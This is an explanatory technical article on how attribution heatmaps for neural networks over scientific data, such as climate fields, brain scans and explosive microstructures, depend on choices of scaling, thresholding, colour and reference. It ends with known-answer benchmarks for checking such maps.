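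## How the maps are drawn over scientific data

Most attribution methods return one score for every pixel in every channel. For a 256 × 256 image with the 13 channels of Sentinel-2, that is 851,968 scores, but the published figure is usually a single coloured picture. To make it, researchers combine the channels, keep or drop the signs, set a scale, hide weak scores and choose colours. Depending on these choices, figures made from identical scores can support different conclusions.

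### Combining the channels

Suppose a weather network reads temperature and humidity. At pixel A the two channels score +3 and −3, and at pixel B both score +2. The choice of rule decides which pixel looks stronger:

| Rule | Pixel A (+3, −3) | Pixel B (+2, +2) | Stronger pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 4 | B |
| Largest magnitude | 3 | 2 | A |
| Sum of magnitudes | 6 | 4 | A |

Simonyan and colleagues took the largest gradient magnitude across the colour channels of a photograph to get a single value per pixel. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 studies, includes this step in its definition of a gradient map. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) sums the magnitudes instead, following SmoothGrad.

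For contributions, only the plain sum across channels preserves conservation. Pixel A raised the output by 3 through temperature and lowered it by 3 through humidity, so its net contribution is zero, and on the figure it looks the same as a pixel the network ignores. Drawing a separate map for each channel avoids this ambiguity, and Jiang and Zavala (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering*, note that such maps may have physical significance.

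When channels have different units, the choice of units can determine which sensitivity has the largest magnitude. Suppose predicted rainfall rises by 0.5 mm per kelvin and 0.001 mm per pascal. Temperature has the larger sensitivity, but if pressure is measured in kilopascals, its sensitivity becomes 1 mm per kilopascal and is the larger of the two. Dividing each channel by its typical spread before training makes the comparison less arbitrary.

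### Signs and scales

*Expresso-AI* (2026), which makes heatmaps for videos of people being assessed for depression, lists four ways to handle the sign of a score: show positive scores, negative scores, both, or magnitudes. Magnitudes work poorly for regression because a pixel that added 3 years to a predicted age looks the same as one that subtracted 3 years. They can also make noise look like signal. If speckle alternates between +1 and −1, averaging neighbouring pixels gives about 0, but taking magnitudes first gives an average of 1. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) draws its maps both as magnitudes and with separate colours for positive and negative scores.

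Plotting software usually stretches the colours over whatever range of scores it receives. A map whose strongest score is 0.02 mm of rain then looks as strong as one that peaks at 2 mm. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) shows the effect by drawing one LRP map on four scales. Each scale ends at either the maximum or the 99th percentile of the scores, taken over that map alone or over a whole set of maps. The paper's preferred scale is shared across the set and ends at the 99th percentile. In regression, a shared scale can also keep the scores' unit, so the colour bar can be labelled in millimetres.

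A shared scale can still mislead if the scores depend on the network's error. Jiang and Zavala differentiate the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, instead of the output. If the loss is the squared error, this multiplies every sensitivity by a number proportional to the error. For the same sensitivities, a prediction that is 4 degrees off gives a map twice as strong as one that is 2 degrees off, and a perfect prediction gives a blank map.

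Capping the colour scale at a percentile limits the effect of outliers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that outliers can make a map uninformative if its scale runs to the maximum score. If one pixel scores 100, pixels that score 1 and 2 get almost the same colour. A cap at the 99th percentile restores the contrast, but in a 256 × 256 image it also gives the top 655 pixels a single colour. In an astronomical image, those pixels may include every star. *Expresso-AI* lets 2% of the scores fall outside the range.

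Some programs rescale each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which moves the zero point. A score of zero lands at 0.25 in a map that runs from −1 to 3, and at 0.75 in one that runs from −3 to 1. The same colour can mean "no contribution" in one figure and a large positive contribution in another. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) rescaled its maps this way, and the scores from two versions of LRP clustered around 0.5.

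### Hiding weak scores

Researchers often remove weak scores to make a map readable. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *PARC*, did this for a network that predicts how temperature and pressure develop after a shock wave hits an explosive. The input is a microscope image of 240 × 240 pixels, white for solid material and black for voids and cracks. Collapsing voids create hotspots, which can set off a detonation, and the researchers wanted to know which voids matter most.

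They computed the gradient of the predicted temperature with respect to each pixel and added up the gradients over all time steps. Because the raw map was fuzzy, they set every value below a threshold to zero, including all the negative ones. They chose the threshold empirically, and the paper doesn't give its value. They then classed the highlighted voids as "critical" and compared them with the rest:

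| | Critical voids | Other voids |
|---|---|---|
| Average diameter | 0.76 µm | 1.25 µm |
| Angle to the shock's direction | 12.8° | 59.2° |
| Length relative to width | 2.37 | 2.37 |

The differences in diameter and angle were highly significant. The angle result also agrees with earlier simulations, in which voids parallel to the shock's path tended to produce hotspots. A slightly different threshold probably wouldn't close the wide gap between 13° and 59°. But the p-values don't account for the choice of threshold that created the two groups, and readers can't see how many voids fell just below it. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds would show whether the differences depend on that choice. The paper also describes most critical voids as elongated, but the other voids are equally elongated on average.

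The missing negative values may matter more. If the network reads white as the larger number, as is usual, a negative gradient marks a pixel where a change from solid towards void would raise the temperature. Someone designing a safer explosive would want to see those pixels. Adding up the time steps hides more, since a pixel with +3 early and −3 later cancels out. The map also explains the predicted temperature, which is one of the network's weaker predictions. Over nine test samples, its average hotspot temperature had a correlation of only 0.40 with the simulations, compared with 0.88 for the total hotspot area.

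Brain researchers have a similar convention of blanking out everything below a significance threshold in statistical maps of brain activity. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can hide. In one experiment, only one cluster passed the threshold, on the right side of the brain, which suggested that only that side had responded. Showing the weaker results revealed a similar but fainter response on the left. The paper presents four possible patterns, ranging from a symmetric response to probable noise, that look identical after thresholding. Results near a threshold are also unstable. When the researchers removed people one at a time from a group of 47, a single removal cut the number of clusters by 25% in one case and raised it by 18% in another.

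Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) suggest outlining strong results and fading weak ones instead of removing them. In one of their figures, opacity falls with the square of the value, so a result at half the threshold appears at a quarter of full opacity. *Highlight Results, Don't Hide Them* (2023) had already applied this method to a project in which about 70 teams analysed the same brain scans. The teams' maps seemed to disagree under a hard threshold, but with fading most of them showed similar patterns of different strength. Many neuroimaging packages can now draw such figures, according to the 2026 paper.

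Hiding weak values is harder to justify in heatmaps of networks than in these statistical maps, because a weak statistic means weak evidence, while a small attribution score is no less certain than a large one. Suppose 100 pixels contribute 0.3 each and 60,000 pixels contribute 0.001 each. The strong pixels add up to 30 and the weak ones to 60, so a threshold of 0.01 would hide two-thirds of the total. Fading helps only partly, because scores this small would be almost invisible. Printing the total of the hidden scores beside the figure would solve the problem.

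### Choosing colours

Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, recommend a diverging colour scale for data centred on a value such as zero. A common one runs from blue through white to red. Software doesn't always put white at zero. If attribution scores run from −1 to 3 and white falls at the midpoint, 1, a score of +0.5 appears pale blue, as though the pixel had lowered the prediction. Setting the limits to −3 and 3 fixes this but leaves the darkest two-thirds of the blue unused. Fitting all the blues between −1 and 0 would make −1 look as strong as +3. Crameri and colleagues advise against squeezing or stretching parts of a colour scale because this distorts the data.

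*Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* draws the same rippled signal in three colour scales, and the diverging scale hides fine detail that a light-to-dark purple scale shows. A single light-to-dark scale is therefore better for a map of magnitudes, which has no sign to display. A blue-to-red scale also fails to show the sign when printed in black and white, because both ends turn a similar dark grey.

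Rainbow scales are worse for either kind of map. Their brightest colour, yellow, lies between the middle and one end, so a moderate score can attract more attention than the strongest one. Elsewhere, a wide greenish band hides real differences. Crameri and colleagues estimate that the resulting visual error exceeds 7% of the displayed range in places, which is over 0.4 years on a scale from −3 to 3 years. They also estimate that 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency, and many of them can't tell red from green of similar lightness.

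Expertise may not protect readers from these effects. In *Susceptibility of domain experts to color manipulation*, Christen, Brugger and Fabrikant (2021) showed brain scans and land-use maps to neuroimaging experts, map experts and lay people, with 134 people in each group. Each person saw one of four colour scales on a black or white background, rated how well the images supported a statement, and ranked other images between two extremes. For the brain scans, the neuroimaging experts' answers varied most, with a spread of 7.34 compared with 5.73 for lay people. The researchers conclude that colour influences these experts more. The result is suggestive, but the spread measures how far each answer lies from the average, so it may include disagreements unrelated to colour. For the land-use maps, the overall spread did not differ significantly between the groups.

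### Placing the map over the data

A half-transparent heatmap laid over a temperature map changes the colours that represent the data. For example, a red score over a blue patch of cold sea appears purple, which is on neither colour bar. This is less of a problem in photographs, where a reader can recognise a dog under almost any tint. For scientific data, researchers can avoid it by drawing the data in grey, drawing the heatmap as contour lines, or placing the two images side by side.

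Showing the underlying image in grey helps, but equal scores still look unequal because a half-transparent colour looks darker over dark tissue than over bright tissue. Crameri and colleagues warn that the lightness of the background changes the contrast of the colours on it. Christen and colleagues found no significant difference in the spread of answers between black and white backgrounds, but those backgrounds were uniform, unlike a brain scan beneath a heatmap.

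Overlays can also look more convincing than they should. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* argues against multiplying scores by the input because this artificially enhances the picture. In regression, the multiplication is justified because it turns a sensitivity into a contribution. But it also copies the input's outlines onto the heatmap, so a close match with a coastline or a skull doesn't show that the map is faithful.

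Coarse maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, must be enlarged to the image's size before they are drawn over it. Enlarging an 8 × 8 map to 256 × 256 spreads each score over a patch of 1,024 pixels, and smooth interpolation hides how few scores there are.

### Unequal cells, gaps and borders

On a grid of latitude and longitude, the area of a cell shrinks towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude, so a cell at 60° covers half the area of one at the equator. If two equally large patches of sea, one at each latitude, both contribute 1 mm to a rainfall forecast, the patch at 60° has its 1 mm spread over twice as many cells, and each cell gets half the score. A rectangular map therefore draws that patch twice as wide and half as strong. Dividing each score by the area of its cell makes the strengths comparable, and an equal-area projection corrects the sizes. The total score for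 each patch needs no correction.

A map of sea temperature has no values over land, but a convolution needs a number in every cell. If a researcher fills the land with zeros, Input×Gradient gives every land cell a score of zero. A gradient map may give the same cells strong scores, although their values never change. If white marks zero on the colour scale, drawing land in white makes it look like sea that contributed nothing, so a colour outside the scale is safer.

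A related problem occurs at the edges of the image, where part of the kernel lies outside the data. Jiang and Zavala explain that networks often pad the image with zeros to keep the output the same size. The earlier kernel for detecting warm edges gives 4 at a real 3 K rise. At the left border, its left column falls on the padding, so even over uniform sea at 280 K it gives 3 × 280 − 5 = 835. A bright frame around a heatmap may therefore come from the padding. The effect is much smaller in maps of departures from the seasonal norm, where zero is an ordinary value. On world maps, ordinary padding also separates the left and right edges, which are neighbours on the globe.

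### Volumes, atlases and group averages

A brain scan is a volume, and a page can show only slices of it. *Brain Structural Saliency Over The Ages* (Taylor, Shock and colleagues, 2022) used scans of 233 × 189 × 197 voxels (3D pixels), so one slice contains about half a percent of the attribution scores. Picking the slice with the strongest score can make a diffuse map look concentrated. Scaling the colors separately for each slice gives every slice a bright spot, even if its scores are low. *Expresso-AI* avoids the same scaling problem in video by using one scale for the whole clip.

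Averaging heatmaps over many people makes sense only if a given voxel is in the same part of every brain. Taylor, Shock and colleagues aligned all their scans to a standard brain before training, then used an atlas, a labelled map of brain regions, to assign each voxel to a region. Researchers can instead align the finished heatmaps, but stretching a region to twice its volume doubles the sum of its scores unless the program corrects for it. In the explosives study, the shock moved the material, crushing the voids and carrying them along. Before training, Nguyen and colleagues used the simulated velocities to trace each temperature field back to the material's original positions, so that the network could relate the hotspots to the voids in the starting image.

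Alignment is never perfect, so averaging maps across people favours large structures that overlap in everyone. If two people each have a score of 3 in the same thin fold of cortex, but the fold is one voxel further left in the second person, the average shows two voxels at 1.5. Opposite signs also cancel, so a region that raises the predicted age for half the group and lowers it for the other half can vanish from the average.

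Thresholding also makes the maps harder to interpret. Taylor, Shock and colleagues kept the top 1% of each person's scores, about 87,000 voxels, and calculated how much of each region these voxels filled. This method selects voxels even when all of a map's scores are weak. The fraction of a region filled can also fall with age simply because scores elsewhere rose.

The order of combining and thresholding the maps also matters. Suppose region P scores 10 in one person and 0 in three others, while region Q scores 2 in all four. P has the higher average, 2.5 compared with 2, but with a threshold of 1.5 for each person, P passes in one person and Q in all four. For its pictures, the brain-age study combines the maps and then applies the threshold. For its regional figures, it applies the threshold to each person first, so the two can rank the same regions differently.

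## Global temperature fields and the choice of reference

The contributions in the three-pixel example so far explain why the network returns 8 for the image (2, 1, 1) and 5 for an image of zeros. Suppose that an ordinary image has the value 1 in every pixel. For the reference (1, 1, 1), the network

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3) + 5$$

returns 2 − 1 + 5 = 6, so the prediction of 8 now differs by only 2. Only $x_1$ differs between the two images, and the shared neuron stays on all the way from one to the other. Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the change in each pixel by the average gradient along that path, therefore gives (2, 0, 0). With the zero reference it gave (2.67, 1.33, −1). The network and the image are the same as before, but $x_3$ no longer lowers the prediction and $x_1$ gets all the credit.

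### Four explanations of one year

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed the same effect on maps of the Earth's air temperature. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from a single climate model. The simulations share the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences, but their chance variations differ. The network takes one simulation's average temperature for a year in each of 10,512 grid cells and predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. To do this well, it must separate the warming common to every simulation from chance variations such as the El Niño cycle, a natural swing in the temperature of the tropical Pacific. After training on 70 simulations, it had an average error of 0.068 °C on the other ten.

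The researchers then explained the prediction for one simulation's map of 2022, which was 15.4 °C. They took three of their four references from the same simulation:

| Reference map | Output at the reference | Difference to explain | Question | Strongest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | What made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
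| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Mamalakis and colleagues take the zero-reference map as a sign that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe above 0 °C. This seems to credit the network with more than the map shows. For a tropical cell at 27 °C, the method multiplies the average gradient by 27, the cell's difference from the reference. Even a network that averaged all the cells would therefore produce a map that is bright in the tropics. If the yearly average in the Himalayas is close to 0 °C, that may be why they look unimportant on this map.

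In the map for 1850–1880, the high latitudes have scores close to zero even though they warmed strongly between that period and 2022, so the network must be barely sensitive to them. The researchers suggest that temperatures there vary so much by chance that they are poor evidence of global warming. In the map for 2025, the tropical Pacific also gets hardly any score, although its temperature differs markedly between 2022 and 2025 because of the El Niño cycle. This is good evidence that the network has learned to ignore the cycle, as it should.

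*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits each Integrated Gradients score into two factors, the distance from the reference and the accumulated gradient. Mapping them separately would show whether a region is bright because the network is sensitive to it or merely because its values are far from the reference.

The network in this study is fully connected. Each of the eight neurons in its first layer takes input from every grid cell, and a second layer of five neurons feeds the output. The choice of reference matters for convolutional networks too, because the reference sets the baseline against which a prediction is explained, whatever the model's architecture. Even in a linear model, the contributions $w_i(x_i - \tilde x_i)$ are undefined until someone chooses the reference $\tilde x$. A convolution layer is also a special case of a fully connected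 layer, in which each neuron gives zero weight to everything outside its window and all the neurons share the same weights.

Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps for every reference in the study, which the researchers attribute to the small network and a nearly linear task. This finding may not carry over to deep convolutional networks either, because the two methods can diverge there.

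Comparisons between methods are fair only if the methods share a reference. A researcher who compares an Integrated Gradients map measured from 1850–1880 with an Input×Gradient map, which is always measured from zero, may mistake a difference in reference for a disagreement between methods. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data were prepared. As Higgs and colleagues point out, if the inputs are standardised before training, zero becomes the average state. The same Input×Gradient code then explains a departure from the average climate instead of from 0 °C.

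### Starting from a reference output

Scientists often know which output they want to compare with, such as a pre-industrial 14.1 °C, but have no particular map in mind. For such cases, Letzgus and colleagues subtract the reference output, $\tilde y$, from the network's own output and explain

$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde y.$$

Many images give the same output, and the explanation depends on which one is the reference. In the three-pixel network, (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 3) both give 6. Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0, 0) with the first as the reference and (0, 0, 2) with the second, so all the attribution moves from $x_1$ to $x_3$. Picking one of these images may bias the explanation, and averaging over many of them takes more computing time. A third option is to keep the original reference image and replace $g$ with max(0, $g$), which works only if $\tilde y$ lies between the output at that image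 and the prediction.

In their auction, the bids are 1,100 and 900 and the base price is 1,000. If the higher bidder comes first, that bidder adds 1,100 to the price and the other adds nothing. If the lower bidder comes first, that bidder adds 900 and the higher bidder adds another 200. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values measured from zero, which are 650 for the higher bidder and 450 for the lower. If the function is instead max(0, price − 1,000), the lower bidder adds nothing in either order, and the scores are 100 and 0.

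Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't need a reference image, but subtracting 1,000 from the network's output bias leaves the bidders' scores essentially the same. The subtraction doesn't change the neurons below, and LRP treats the bias as an unexplained remainder. The network itself has to change, and Letzgus and colleagues offer two ways to do this.

The first, restructuring, rewrites the last layers without any training. The auction can be written as a network with three hidden neurons,

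$$f = \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

For these bids the neurons have the values 2,000, 200 and 0, so they contribute 1,000, 100 and 0 to the price. The first neuron carries the average bid and drowns out the second, which carries the difference between the bids. The researchers therefore subtract a reference value from each neuron,

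$$\tilde a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_j - t),$$

and choose $t$ so that the reference values alone would produce the output $\tilde y$. They call this flooding. Here $t = 100$, and the reference values are 1,900, 100 and 0, which give a price of 950 + 50 = 1,000. What remains of the neurons is 100, 100 and 0, so the average and the difference now contribute 50 each.

A ReLU with a value subtracted from its output isn't something LRP can handle directly, so the method replaces each one with three ordinary ReLUs that add up to the same thing. The rewritten network returns exactly $f(x) - \tilde y$ for every input. The table applies LRP to the auction with the γ-rule at γ = 2.5 in the first layer, as in the paper's own tests, and leaves out the biases:

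| Method | Bidder at 1,100 | Bidder at 900 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from 0 | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| Shapley values from 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| LRP from 0 | 681 | 419 | 1,100 |
| LRP from 0, scaled to sum to 100 | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| LRP from 0, minus 500 for each bidder | 181 | −81 | 100 |
| LRP after restructuring | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Restructuring comes close to the Shapley values. The two quick fixes reach the right total but divide it badly.

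The second way, retraining, fits a new network to $f(x) - \tilde y$, using only examples whose predictions fall in a chosen band around the reference. Training usually starts from the original weights. Letzgus and colleagues advise freezing the output bias, because otherwise training may only shift that bias and leave the explanation unchanged. Retraining works for any architecture, but it needs suitable data and must be repeated for every reference value. The new network may also reach similar predictions by different means. Letzgus and colleagues warn that it can pick up shortcuts the original didn't use, or lose ones it did.

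The paper's chemistry example shows how large the difference can be. The researchers retrained a network that predicts the energy of molecules, using the average energy per atom as the reference. The two networks had similar average errors, 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. When the researchers stretched one bond of a molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. The retrained network's heatmap clearly marked the stretched bond, while the original's hardly changed. The paper presents this as a benefit of the better reference, but part of the contrast may arise because the retrained network predicted a larger energy change.

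### How well the two approaches work

Letzgus and colleagues tested both approaches, restructuring and retraining, on five small datasets with 4 to 13 inputs, few enough to compute exact Shapley values for comparison. They scaled the squared error so that random scores with the correct total would have an error of 1. Compared with rescaling the original LRP scores, restructuring lowered the error by more than 22% and retraining lowered it by 17%. Subtracting an equal amount from every input did far worse, with errors as high as 47.

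The ranking is fairly consistent, although retraining did slightly better than restructuring in several cases. The remaining errors are not small, and for restructuring they ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the dataset and the reference value. None of the five datasets contains images, and the comparison assumes that Shapley values are correct.

The demonstration on images uses VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on photographs, with new final layers that estimate age from a face. The researchers trained it on about 20,000 portraits of 200 × 200 pixels and restructured it for reference ages of 10, 40 and 80. With a reference age of 80, the scores for a 96-year-old concentrate around the eyes, but with a reference age of 10 they are large and positive all over the face, which isn't very informative. The researchers conclude that a nearby reference is often more interesting than a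 distant one.

In the portrait of the baby, who wears a hat, the hat and hairline gained importance with reference ages above 10. The network seemed to treat the hat as a sign of greater age, and the researchers suggest that it may have mistaken the hat for white hair. If so, the older references revealed a fault that the nearest one would not have revealed.

For a 50-year-old relative to age 40, the map has no strong scores, and the researchers infer that the face has no features unusual for its age group. That doesn't quite follow, because if the network's estimate is near 50, the scores must still add up to about ten years. The map shows only that this total is made up of many small scores.

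These three portraits were interpreted by eye, with no Shapley values to check them against. The maps also depend on choices the researchers made by hand. When the predicted age was below the reference, they modified the flooding formula to lower neurons with negative weights by $t$ and raise those with positive weights by $t/4$. For the convolution layers, they used the α1β0-rule, which drops negative contributions.

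A reference can also be too close to the image. As the reference approaches the image, each contribution approaches the gradient times a tiny change, so the gradient's noise carries over to the map. Higgs and colleagues saw the start of this in a simple chaotic system with three variables, where Shapley values computed using only real states close to the one being explained resembled a sensitivity map. Numerical errors also matter more when the difference in output is small. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains Earth-system models with Integrated Gradients, reports the gap between the summed scores and the true difference as a percentage of that difference. A gap of 0.1 °C would be under 1% for the zero-degree reference in the temperature study, but a third of the total for 2025.

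### References that never occur

A common reference is the climatological mean, the long-term average of each field. *GNN-VIEW* uses it, and so does *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather forecasting that describes it as a "neutral atmospheric state". But an average can be a state that never occurs. If a patch of sea is frozen at −20 °C in half of all winters and open at 0 °C in the other half, its average is −10 °C, which may not occur in any winter. Higgs and colleagues note that such averages are common in high-dimensional data and may cause problems for a network trained only on realistic states.

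The 1850–1880 reference in the temperature study is open to this objection because a 31-year average is smoother than any single year in the training data. The risk is probably modest, since yearly averages are already smooth and the task is nearly linear. Users can check such a reference by running the network on it and comparing the output with the known value. If the output were wrong, for example 20 °C for the average map of 1850–1880, a heatmap measured from it would explain the wrong difference.

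A blurred copy of the input can replace the average as the reference, but this changes what the heatmap measures. *GeoXplain* (2026) uses a blurred reference for weather models and leaves other references to future work. A broad warm region looks almost the same after smoothing, so it can get only a small score, while a sharp front can get a large one. The heatmap therefore shows what fine detail adds to the forecast, but little of what the large-scale pattern contributes.

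Expected Gradients averages the maps from many real references. For the three-pixel network, averaging over (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) gives (2.33, 0.67, −0.5). These scores sum to 2.5, the difference between 8 and the average reference output of 5.5. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews work that found this more stable than using a single reference. Its own method defines the reference among the model's predictions instead of its inputs, an idea close to the reference output. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) gives more weight to references that score well on a fitness measure. Its candidates include all-black and all-white images, which have no obvious counterpart in a temperature field.

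Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, go further and generate a new reference for each image. They train an image generator to produce a healthy version of a patient's scan and use it as the reference for Integrated Gradients. Their networks are classifiers, but the comparison bears directly on the use of averages. The table gives the share of the total score that fell outside the region experts had marked as diseased:

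| Reference | Pressure recordings of the gullet | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Mean of normal images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 50 random training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Generated healthy version | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

On the brain scans, the mean of normal images did much worse as a reference than zeros. The generated references did best on all three datasets, but at least 60% of the score still fell outside the marked region.

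These shares measure only plausibility. The researchers also tried removing pixels in order of their scores. Even a map restricted to the marked region did poorly on that test, so they don't treat the test as a measure of faithfulness in these settings.

Generated references can also make a map look more reliable than it is. If the healthy version differs from the scan only at the tumour, every other pixel has a change of zero and therefore a score of zero. The map will highlight the tumour even if the network relies mainly on a scanner mark in the corner. In that case the scores would sum to nearly zero, because replacing the tumour would barely change the output, but readers could not see this if the colour scale were stretched to fit the map.

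A climate scientist could try the same approach with a version of 2022 that has the same weather but no warming. Higgs and colleagues describe a study that used convolutional networks to construct versions of extreme weather events at different levels of global warming, though for a different purpose.

### Impossible fields along the path

Even if the reference and the image are both real fields, the intermediate fields on the straight path between them may be unrealistic. Suppose the reference has a cyclone over Ireland and the image has one over Norway. Halfway along the path, the field contains both cyclones at half strength. Averaging over many real references doesn't help, because each path still runs between unrelated states.

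The objection is weaker for yearly temperatures when the reference is another year. A map halfway between 2022 and 2025 looks much like an ordinary year, whereas a map halfway between 2022 and a uniform 0 °C has tropics at about 13 °C. Higgs and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much such unrealistic fields distort the heatmaps of realistic Earth-system models, although early experiments with synthetic data suggest the effect matters. They recommend choosing references from realistic states, such as an observed day with a similar large-scale pattern. That shortens the path from reference to input and makes impossible fields less likely.

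### Choosing the question first

Researchers can change the result by choosing a different reference. With the same network and 2022 temperature map, a researcher who believes that the tropics drive the prediction can publish the heatmap for the zero reference, and one who favours the Himalayas can publish the heatmap for the 1850–1880 reference. Stating a reference output limits this choice only partly, as the two three-pixel references with an output of 6 show.

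Mamalakis and colleagues see the freedom to choose a reference as an advantage, because researchers can use different references to answer different scientific questions. They found that geoscientists who published heatmaps typically didn't discuss the reference, and they ask researchers to state which one they used. Sarpong and Commey include the choice of reference in a ten-item checklist of assumptions to report with any attribution.

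When researchers report the reference, readers can see which question they used a map to answer, but not how many other references they tried. Researchers could address this more directly by fixing the question before making any maps. Where several references are defensible, they can publish the map for each one, along with the network's output at that reference, so that readers can see which regions stand out in every map. In the temperature study, the North Pacific and the Southern Ocean stand out for all three references taken from the simulation, so claims about them depend less on the choice of reference than claims about the Himalayas or the tropics.

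## Synthetic climate and shape images with known contributions

Fixing the reference defines what a heatmap should show, but doesn't establish whether the heatmap is correct. Real climate data come with no correct heatmap for comparison. In a known-answer benchmark, researchers instead define a function whose contributions they know, train a network to imitate it, and compare the network's heatmaps with those contributions.

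### A million artificial oceans

In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind for regression. They generated a million maps of sea surface temperature on a coarse grid of 458 ocean cells. The values are random departures from the seasonal norm, drawn with correlations between cells estimated from monthly observations.

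The output stands for something like the climate of one region. It is a sum with one term for each cell:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each function $C_i$ depends only on cell $i$ and consists of six straight segments with random slopes that are similar in neighbouring cells. Warming and cooling a cell by the same amount can have effects of different sizes, as happens with El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. $C_i(0) = 0$ for every cell, so an ocean at its normal temperature gives an output of zero. Relative to that reference, the true contribution of cell $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$.

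For example, suppose $C_i$ rises with a slope of 2 until the cell is 1 unit above normal, then falls with a slope of −1. At 1.5 units above normal, the cell contributes 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.

The researchers trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, its R² (the share of the variation in the output that the predictions account for) was slightly above 0.99. A linear regression reached only 0.65, so the task is nonlinear. They deliberately made the training set unrealistically large because the known contributions are a fair standard only if the network approximates $F$ closely.

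They then correlated each heatmap with the true contributions, cell by cell, and averaged over the test maps:

| Heatmap | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 |
| SmoothGrad | about 0 |
| Input×Gradient | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion, cell by cell | about 0.8 |
| LRP-z | about 0.8 |
| Input×Gradient, applied to the linear regression | about 0.55 |

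In one test map, the eastern tropical Pacific raised the output and the tropical Atlantic lowered it. The four methods that score 0.8 on average all reproduced this pattern. The gradient map reversed the sign in both regions, and its correlation with the truth was −0.08.

### An exact map of an inexact network

For occlusion and Integrated Gradients, a correlation of 0.8 instead of 1 is due to the difference between the network and $F$, apart from small numerical errors. Both methods would give the correct contributions if the network had learned $F$ perfectly. Occlusion would do so because setting cell $i$ to zero changes $F$ by exactly $C_i(x_i)$. Integrated Gradients multiplies the cell's value by the average gradient between zero and that value. In the example cell, the average gradient between 0 and 1.5 is 1, so the result is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is correct.

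The linear regression shows this even more clearly. Input×Gradient gives the exact contributions to a linear model's output, but its maps correlate at only 0.55 with the true contributions to $F$ because the regression approximates $F$ badly.

A network with an R² of 0.99 can differ this much from the function it approximates because neighbouring cells carry nearly the same information. Suppose cells $a$ and $b$ always have equal values, as do cells $c$ and $d$. Then a network that computes $a + b + c + d$ makes the same predictions as the true function $2a + 2c$. When $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ and $d$ are −1, the true contributions are (2, 0, −2, 0) and the network's are (1, 1, −1, −1). A map that showed the network's contributions exactly would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the true contributions.

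So the benchmark tests the network and the method together, which is the relevant test for a scientist who wants to learn about the climate. Even when the network is trained on 900,000 maps, compared with the 1,200 that a century of monthly observations would provide, the best heatmaps share only about 64% of their variance with the truth (0.8 squared).

For the example cell, Input×Gradient would multiply the value, 1.5, by the slope there, −1, and give −1.5 instead of 1.5. Roughly 60% of the values in this benchmark lie beyond at least one such bend, so Input×Gradient should have done worse than Integrated Gradients if the network had learned the bends exactly. Their similar averages suggest that the network learned a smoother response for each cell, although the paper doesn't test this.

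Correlation is also a lenient measure for regression because it doesn't change if every score doubles or rises by the same amount. If the true contributions are (−1, 0, 1), a map of (1, 2, 3) has a perfect correlation of 1 but shows no negative contributions, and its total is 6 instead of 0. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method finds the right pattern, but not whether its scores are right in millimetres or degrees.

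### No interactions between cells

Because $F$ is a sum of separate terms, no cell's effect depends on any other cell. This makes the true contributions easy to derive, but it also removes the cases where methods disagree most. For any such sum, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values all give the same scores. Occlusion's main weakness is that it can miss or double-count joint effects, which can't happen here unless the network has learned interactions that $F$ doesn't contain.

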